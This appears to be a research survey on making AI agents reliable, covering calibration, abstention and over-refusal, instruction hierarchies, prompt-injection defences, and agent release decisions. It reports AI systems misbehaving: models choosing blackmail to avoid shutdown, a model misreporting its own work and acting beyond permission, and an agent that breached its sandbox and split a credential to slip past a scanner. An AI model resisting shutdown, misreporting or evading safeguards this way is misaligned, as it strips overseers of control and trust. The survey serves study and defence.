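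Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems. Each cell below gives the results before training, after training with the correctness reward alone, and after training with the combined reward, in that order.

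| Training and test | Accuracy | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 39.7% / 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, other subjects | 53.3% / 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Maths, same kind of question | 56.1% / 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 0.47 / 0.67 |
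| Maths, other subjects | 47.8% / 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.60 |

The correctness reward improved the model's answers but left its stated confidence useless for finding errors. With the combined reward, accuracy was nearly the same on the kind of question used in training, and stated confidence was much more reliable. The similar accuracy gives no sign that the combined reward helped the model solve harder problems, although an average might not reveal a change on the few hardest ones.

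The gain for unsupervised work is modest. A discrimination of 0.69 is well below the 0.87 needed in the earlier invoice example, so an owner who checked only the answers the model was unsure of would still miss many errors. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The model could also be highly confident in several answers that contradicted each other.

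Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reflect on its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the reflection, which also made its answers less than half as long.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict when the ordinarily trained one was wrong. This cut calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA without changing the answers. It is the study's purest deployment-enabling gain, because the model that answers cannot have become more capable. But the method requires running two models, and its calibration error on other subjects was 0.24, slightly worse than with the combined reward.

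Another result from the study complicates the idea that calibration does not affect capability. The team had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This gave higher average accuracy over seven datasets than a plain majority vote. Better calibration can therefore produce more correct answers, though this method requires more computation.

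By contrast, a version first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration in the maths experiment, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra examples made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

Researchers have since proposed many variants, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recent ones don't reward honesty. One penalises the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. The problem is easier to see without the smoothing, when a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%. A regulator or buyer therefore can't assume that "calibration training" produces honest confidence.

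*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. Its stated aim is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which suggests some loss of accuracy remains a concern.

### Training models to decline

A simpler approach is to reward the model for declining questions it would probably get wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is Kalai and colleagues' rule in different notation. The suggested values are *λ* = 1 for homework help and *λ* = 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%.

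*TruthRL* (2025), which sets the penalty at 1, explains why penalising wrong answers changes a model's behaviour. The popular training algorithm GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the average. Suppose the model doesn't know the answer, and half of its attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading every attempt gets 0, so training favours neither response. With the penalty, the wrong answers score below the average and "I don't know" scores above it.

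But the same mechanism can stop a model from learning. If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, answering earns it −0.4 points on average, so early in training it learns to decline. Once it declines on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the algorithm has no better attempts to reinforce. The model then never gets the practice that might have raised its chances to 80%. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and shows the training dynamics in Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The trap prevents accuracy from rising and can even lower it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse and proposes a repair.

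Abstention training can therefore leave a model less capable, at least compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Developers can also choose how strongly to train a model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found across several models and datasets that the size of the reward for declining to answer directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucinations.

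A model may lose little skill from abstention training if it already has its skills before the training starts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) began with Qwen3-8B, a finished model that rarely declined to answer, even when it was wrong. After training with a reward based on retrieved documents, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The study measured usefulness separately by forcing the model to answer, so that caution would not count as lost skill. It attributes the selective declining to the training, in which the easiest way for the model to earn more reward while changing little is to keep the right answers it is confident in and admit uncertainty elsewhere.

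For the owner, however, a model that declines 55.2% of questions hands more than half of the work back to someone else.

All these abstention results come from question answering, where a model that declines a question only leaves it unanswered. An agent may need to decline to continue halfway through a task, after it has already changed files or made a payment.

### Hallucination rates in current models

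The benchmark company Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

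The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 at the start of November 2026, so it got 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%. In September, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis had measured was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Even a model that knows little can get a rate that low, but only by declining nearly everything it doesn't know.

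The figures below show how models reduced their errors. I calculated them by combining the published scores, then rounded them. The September and April figures use an older set of questions than the November ones.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
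| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5.5, the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis listed in April, mainly because it answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly. It declined only 3 points more. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but made far fewer errors, because it declined more than a third of the questions. These models come from different companies, so the comparison does not show which training methods produced the difference.

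Which of the two November models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads 68 points to 59, and with a 1-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon leads 54 to 46. With Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming neither changed its behaviour when told the rule. An owner who wanted to use answers without checking them would choose Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers.

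When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, after the company had removed the questions that models found too easy, the best net score was 54.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An ordinary accuracy test would show an improvement because it counts only the right answers.

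The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models are often harder to interpret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's rate is clearly lower than Sol's in both versions, but the rate alone doesn't show whether Astra answered more questions correctly or declined to answer more of them.

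### Agents that act over many steps

For an agent, confidence in the next step is less useful than confidence in the whole task. An agent may be right to click on a product and still end up buying the wrong one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore trained an agent so that its confidence at each step would predict whether the entire run would succeed. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model that Damani and colleagues used, and worked in three simulated settings: household chores described in text, text adventure games and an online shop. It was trained on recordings of earlier runs, and the reward again used a score that favours honest confidence.

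Discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the setting. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step. These gains are in predicting failure rather than avoiding it. The 4.3 multiple also implies that the agent usually failed in at least some settings, because no group of steps can lead to success more than 100% of the time.

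The trained agent could predict at its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, though it showed some early signs of this ability in the text games. An owner could therefore give the likely failures to a person before the agent changed anything, but would get little warning when a run went wrong on a task the agent normally completes.

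Confidence of this kind could help separate the tasks that GPT-5 always completed in METR's tests from those it always failed. Someone would still have to check its work on the tasks with mixed results.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the effect of tools on calibration depends on the type of tool, and that web search systematically makes agents overconfident because the results are noisy. A model trained to be well calibrated on closed-book questions could therefore become overconfident again when it can search the web. The paper's proposed remedy is also reinforcement learning.

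Agent benchmarks still give developers little reason to teach agents to abstain. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. That removes the reward for inventing a precedent. But an agent that handed the case back to a lawyer would presumably get no credit either, so it would still do better to guess.

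## Training experiments on instruction-following and robustness

An agent that reads emails, web pages and documents will find instructions from both its owner and strangers. If it can't tell which to obey, somebody has to watch it, however accurate and well calibrated it is. Developers have tried to fix this by training models to rank instructions by their source. Related training helps agents cope with broken tools and unclear requests, or act well when following their instructions could cause harm.

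### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) traced many attacks on language models to the models often giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They proposed ranking the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, above the user's messages, and the user's messages above anything a tool returns, such as a web page. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should agree to a customer's request to switch to Spanish, but not to a request to buy a car for $1.

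The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

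The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack it had left out. The model scored about the same on general capability as one trained without these examples, but it refused more harmless requests on two tests whose requests were designed to look suspicious. Wallace and colleagues ended by asking whether models could become robust enough "to enable high-stakes agentic applications", so wider use was already one of their aims.

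OpenAI later put developers on a separate rank between its own system messages and users. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the four-rank rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response satisfies both, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

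If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program could grade. They kept the tasks easy so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction. During training, another model wrote the conflicting messages and adjusted them to target whatever GPT-5-Mini was currently getting wrong. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

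| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the higher-ranked instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisted planted instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted planted instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Handled harmless requests, the study's own test | 79% | 100% |
| Handled harmless requests, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science | 83% | 83% |
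| Competition maths | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training improved the model almost entirely in ways that make it easier to deploy. The model became much better at ignoring instructions from people it should not obey, while its science and maths scores hardly changed and its chat answers got slightly worse.

Leaving the harmless requests out of the training data raised average resistance slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. A company that published only the resistance score could therefore improve it by making its model refuse more.

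Other teams have changed the training design. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to reason about which instruction ranks higher before it starts the task. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system message as a constraint and maximises usefulness to the user within it, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, so the model must learn to settle ten kinds of conflict.

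In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples in which two whole tasks conflict. They generated 9,544 artificial examples of such conflicts. In one, the system message tells the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user tells it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message.

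The researchers divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance without conflict. After training, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, both small open models, on realistic tasks unlike those in training. Average scores on eight tests without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. In one case, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command found in a software project's documentation, while the trained model summarised the project and asked first. Its owner could let it read unfamiliar projects with less worry, although it now asks for permission more often.

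### Resistance to planted instructions

Planted instructions are the main reason not to let an agent read the open web unsupervised. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), 32 model configurations fully adopted the planted instruction in about 32% of cases.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to resist such instructions. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, and WASP tests web navigation.

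| Measure | Before training | Cruder method | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% |

The cruder method got a perfect security score because it trained the model to ignore the last instruction in its input. In ordinary use, that instruction was often the user's request, so the agent sometimes produced nothing.

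The final method is harder to classify. The model's score for ordinary work on AgentDojo rose 25 points, but its science and web navigation scores fell slightly. A regulator who looked only at AgentDojo might conclude that the method produced a large capability gain. The training examples were general requests, not agent tasks, so the training probably helped the model use skills it already had.

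The low attack success rates rose under stronger tests. *SecPO* (2026) used three adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. The most successful worked 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against the study's new model. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini also looked weaker against people who could keep trying. Paid testers got it to break its rules on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% with a second model checking the answers. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model succeeded, but the testers made 52 attempts per task on average.

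Does this training let an owner give the agent more access? Suppose an agent handles suppliers' emails, one in 100 contains a planted instruction, and obeying one costs $5,000. A person can check the agent's response to an email for $2.

| Share of planted instructions obeyed | Expected loss per unchecked email |
|---|---|
| 14.7% | $7.35 |
| 1.9% | $0.95 |
| 13.3% | $6.65 |
| 94.0% | $47.00 |

The owner should keep the check at 14.7% but can drop it at 1.9%. So the training would be enough to let the model handle email unsupervised if attackers were no better than those in AgentDojo. Against attackers as good as those in the later study, even the best-defended model would need checking. The rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only illustrative.

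Unlike random errors, attackers also respond to what owners do. If many companies stop checking their agents' email, planting instructions becomes more profitable, and more than one email in 100 may contain them. An owner who drops the check because of last year's attack rate could be underestimating the current rate.

### Faulty tools and unclear requests

Most failures involve no attacker. For example, a tool may time out, or a customer may change their mind halfway through. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents in computer-generated environments with simulated users and introduced such problems in up to half of the practice runs. They made the problems harder only once the agent did nearly as well with them as without them.

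The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on separate tests, averaged over six kinds of task, including airline customer service, food delivery and travel booking. The comparison model was trained with the same type of reinforcement learning but without the added problems.

| Training | Success with problems | Success without problems | Tasks solved at least once in four tries, without problems |
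|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 28.7% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| With added problems | 32.1% | 37.7% | 57.8% |

Ordinary training made the agent more accurate but barely more robust. Before training, its success rate on tasks with problems was 75% of its rate on tasks without them, and afterward it was 76%. Adding problems to the training raised that figure to 85%. Capability research was therefore a poor substitute for direct work on this kind of robustness.

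But the direct work also seems to have raised capability a little. The last column, a rough measure of what the agent can do at its best, is 3.4 points higher than with ordinary training. A difference this small could be chance on tests of this size, though the ordinary success rate improved on all six kinds of task.

Adding too many problems during training can make a model worse. When the team added problems to every practice run, a smaller model did worse on ordinary delivery tasks than when it trained with none. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that a small model tolerated occasional tool failures in training but got clearly worse when 10% of tool calls failed. The method can still work at full scale. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports large gains under imperfect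 conditions and equal or slightly better scores on standard agent tests.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared 21 models and found that larger models did not consistently have a smaller performance gap between clean and faulty conditions, so scale alone may not solve the problem. Training a small model on problems such as altered tool descriptions closed about 27% of its gap on tool failures during a task, even though the training included no such failures. The study suggests that the model had learned to keep retrying.

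An agent that retries a failed booking doesn't need anyone to restart it, so its owner can leave it unattended for longer. The same persistence would be dangerous if the agent treated a denied permission as another error to work around.

### Obedience and good aims

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues cite a recent incident as motivation for their work. OpenAI agents being tested broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because they expected to find information that would help them with the tests. Some had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. Ranking instructions better might have stopped those agents.

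Training a model to prioritise higher-ranked instructions would not help if those instructions were harmful. Under the rule that Guo and colleagues use, lower-ranked instructions can only narrow the set of responses that higher-ranked ones allow. If the highest-ranked instructions allow only harmful responses, a user cannot get a harmless one. Their safety results therefore depend on who writes those instructions. With a safety policy in the system message, training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. If an operator wrote a harmful policy there instead, training would presumably make the model follow it more reliably too, unless the model's other training made it refuse.

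A model with good aims would refuse a harmful action because it objected to the harm. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model was told to serve American interests and learned that an employee planned to shut it down. Models that chose blackmail often did so to follow their instructions, arguing that they could not serve American interests once they were shut down.

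The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons (about 30 million) | about 3% |
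| The same with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, without tools or any goal of its own. This data still worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. The quality of the reasoning seems to explain much of this. Misbehaviour was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

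Training on test-like cases improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data did both. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An owner who gave an agent more access because of its blackmail score could therefore be badly misled.

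In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

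The aims taught in these experiments include some deference. The instructions that produced the best reasoned examples told the model to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. In one advice example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without approval. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests automating low-impact defences that are easy to reverse, while requiring a person's approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

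This training could therefore increase or reduce an agent's autonomy. An agent that won't blackmail or sabotage anyone is safer to trust with company email, but it may hand more of the highest-stakes decisions back to people. The experiments measured misbehaviour, so they don't show how much work an owner would save or whether the model got better at ordinary tasks.

### Ten failures in small models

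People no longer need to devise the methods for some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small open models. Each group of agents worked on one alignment failure, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip.

The score for a test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

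(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a score from 40% to 88% is 80% of the possible improvement. The team took the geometric mean of the improvements across the tests for each failure, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

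| Failure | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying planted instructions | 79% |
| Obeying jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

Sycophancy, jailbreaks and planted instructions are all cases of too much compliance, so progress on them makes a model less obedient to the wrong people. The numbers are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of many attempts, typically 150 to 200. But the methods worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results.

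Anthropic says the fixes do not degrade capabilities, while the later version of the study says they "largely" preserve them. The check behind both statements covered general knowledge, maths and instruction-following. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's, so small losses and gains of any size could pass. To find out whether reliability research raises capability, a regulator would need a check that also looked for gains and included long agent tasks.

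Nobody would give these small models much access, so a follow-up experiment is more relevant to real products. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and achieved 65% of the possible improvement across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison covers only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were equally safe to run unsupervised.

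Automated research can also give owners false confidence. The study detected cheating by its agents in 2.4% of attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The risk is greatest where no test can establish whether a fix worked.

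The training itself is too small to reach the MIRI draft's limits on training runs. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, even 200 runs of 30 minutes each take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations in total.

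## What agent releases and surveys of users show

Companies restrict agents that misbehave, and users give more freedom to agents that work well. This fits the idea that unreliability keeps agents under supervision. But companies also restrict agents for reasons unrelated to reliability, and they release some agents they know have faults.

An ordinary release is weak evidence either way, because the new model is usually more capable, more reliable and cheaper than the old one. Better evidence comes from cases where capability and reliability moved in opposite directions, or where a company withdrew an agent and later brought it back.

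### A more capable model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the first kind. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas and not reliable enough to release safely.

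One area was honesty, as the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough.

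OpenAI withheld this model from customers because it was unreliable, even though it was better at the kind of work that makes an agent valuable. This strongly supports the premise that unreliability limits what agents are allowed to do.

But OpenAI withheld the model from everyone, including people who would have checked all its work. An agent that makes honest mistakes can still be worth using under supervision, but one that misreports its actions is harder to supervise because reviewers often start from the agent's own account of what it did. In the earlier invoice example, checking everything costs $10 an invoice. If an agent with 95% accuracy gave false reports that made the reviewer miss a fifth of its errors, the cost would rise to $15. So honesty research can make supervised work cheaper and unsupervised work possible.

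The decision also came at an unusual time. Earlier that month, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described warnings from former researchers, resignations at the company, and a staff meeting where chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the same model. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's verdict, and the word "quite" suggests a near miss.

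### What the next model had to achieve

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The new model's reliability had not clearly improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's document describing a model's safety tests. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Failure to report honestly was also one of the two problems that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

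The standard for release seems to be roughly that a new model should not be much worse than the last one. It can block a model that regresses badly, but a company could keep meeting it with increasingly capable agents whose error rates stay the same. Mowshowitz considers even an equal score a step backward, because the challenge grows with capability and the tests become more misleading.

OpenAI's tests may overestimate how reliable GPT-6.2 Astra is in ordinary use, because the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and it may behave better when it does. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring models during training and use, and having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model in outside tests by Gray Swan, which is somewhat reassuring, although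 it may have recognised those tests too.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. Not all of these requirements concern reliability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside check on whether the model would help people misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported four days later that an early version, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later.

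Even an agent that never made a mistake would have had to go through this check, and it might have done worse, because an agent that follows instructions perfectly would also follow instructions from a bioterrorist. Research on refusals and research on reliability can therefore both lead to an earlier release, but only reliability research makes an agent's ordinary work more dependable.

The cancellation also applied to one model rather than a whole generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is the system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

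### An agent that OpenAI withdrew and restored

A few months earlier, OpenAI had paused its own staff's access to an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

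In one test, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public project it was working on had instructions for contributors to submit their results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the software meant to confine it) and then submitted the results on GitHub. It followed the project's instructions over its user's, which is the failure that training on instruction hierarchies is meant to prevent.

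In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the program ran. Its messages to the user disclosed what it was doing. Each step could look harmless on its own, so OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer enough.

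These failures came from the ability to keep working on a task for a long time, which an agent also needs to do a week's work. A model that gives up after ten minutes can't spend an hour attacking its sandbox. Older models were safer here partly because they were less capable. The increase in capability therefore created a new need for reliability research.

OpenAI made several changes before restoring access:

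- It wrote new tests based on the failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, after finding that its models became worse at this as a run went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. Staff regained limited access, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

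This is the closest thing to an on-off experiment in the public record, since the agent lost autonomy when it misbehaved and gained autonomy once the misbehaviour was fixed. However, OpenAI made the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the restored access was due to reliability training. The monitor alone might have been enough. Because the monitor is a form of supervision, the agent also did not get back the same autonomy it had before.

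If monitors can do this job, companies have another way to let agents work with fewer people watching, and a ban on reliability training would hold back autonomy less than its drafters expected. The cost looks manageable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August at about 20%. That adds 20 cents to a task that costs $1 to run, compared with $10 for a person's check in the invoice example. But a person still has to check each false alarm. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

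### Limits that better reliability would not have lifted

Other restrictions from the same summer had little to do with mistakes. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had left it short of computing power. A more reliable model would not have eased the shortage and might have worsened it by attracting more customers.

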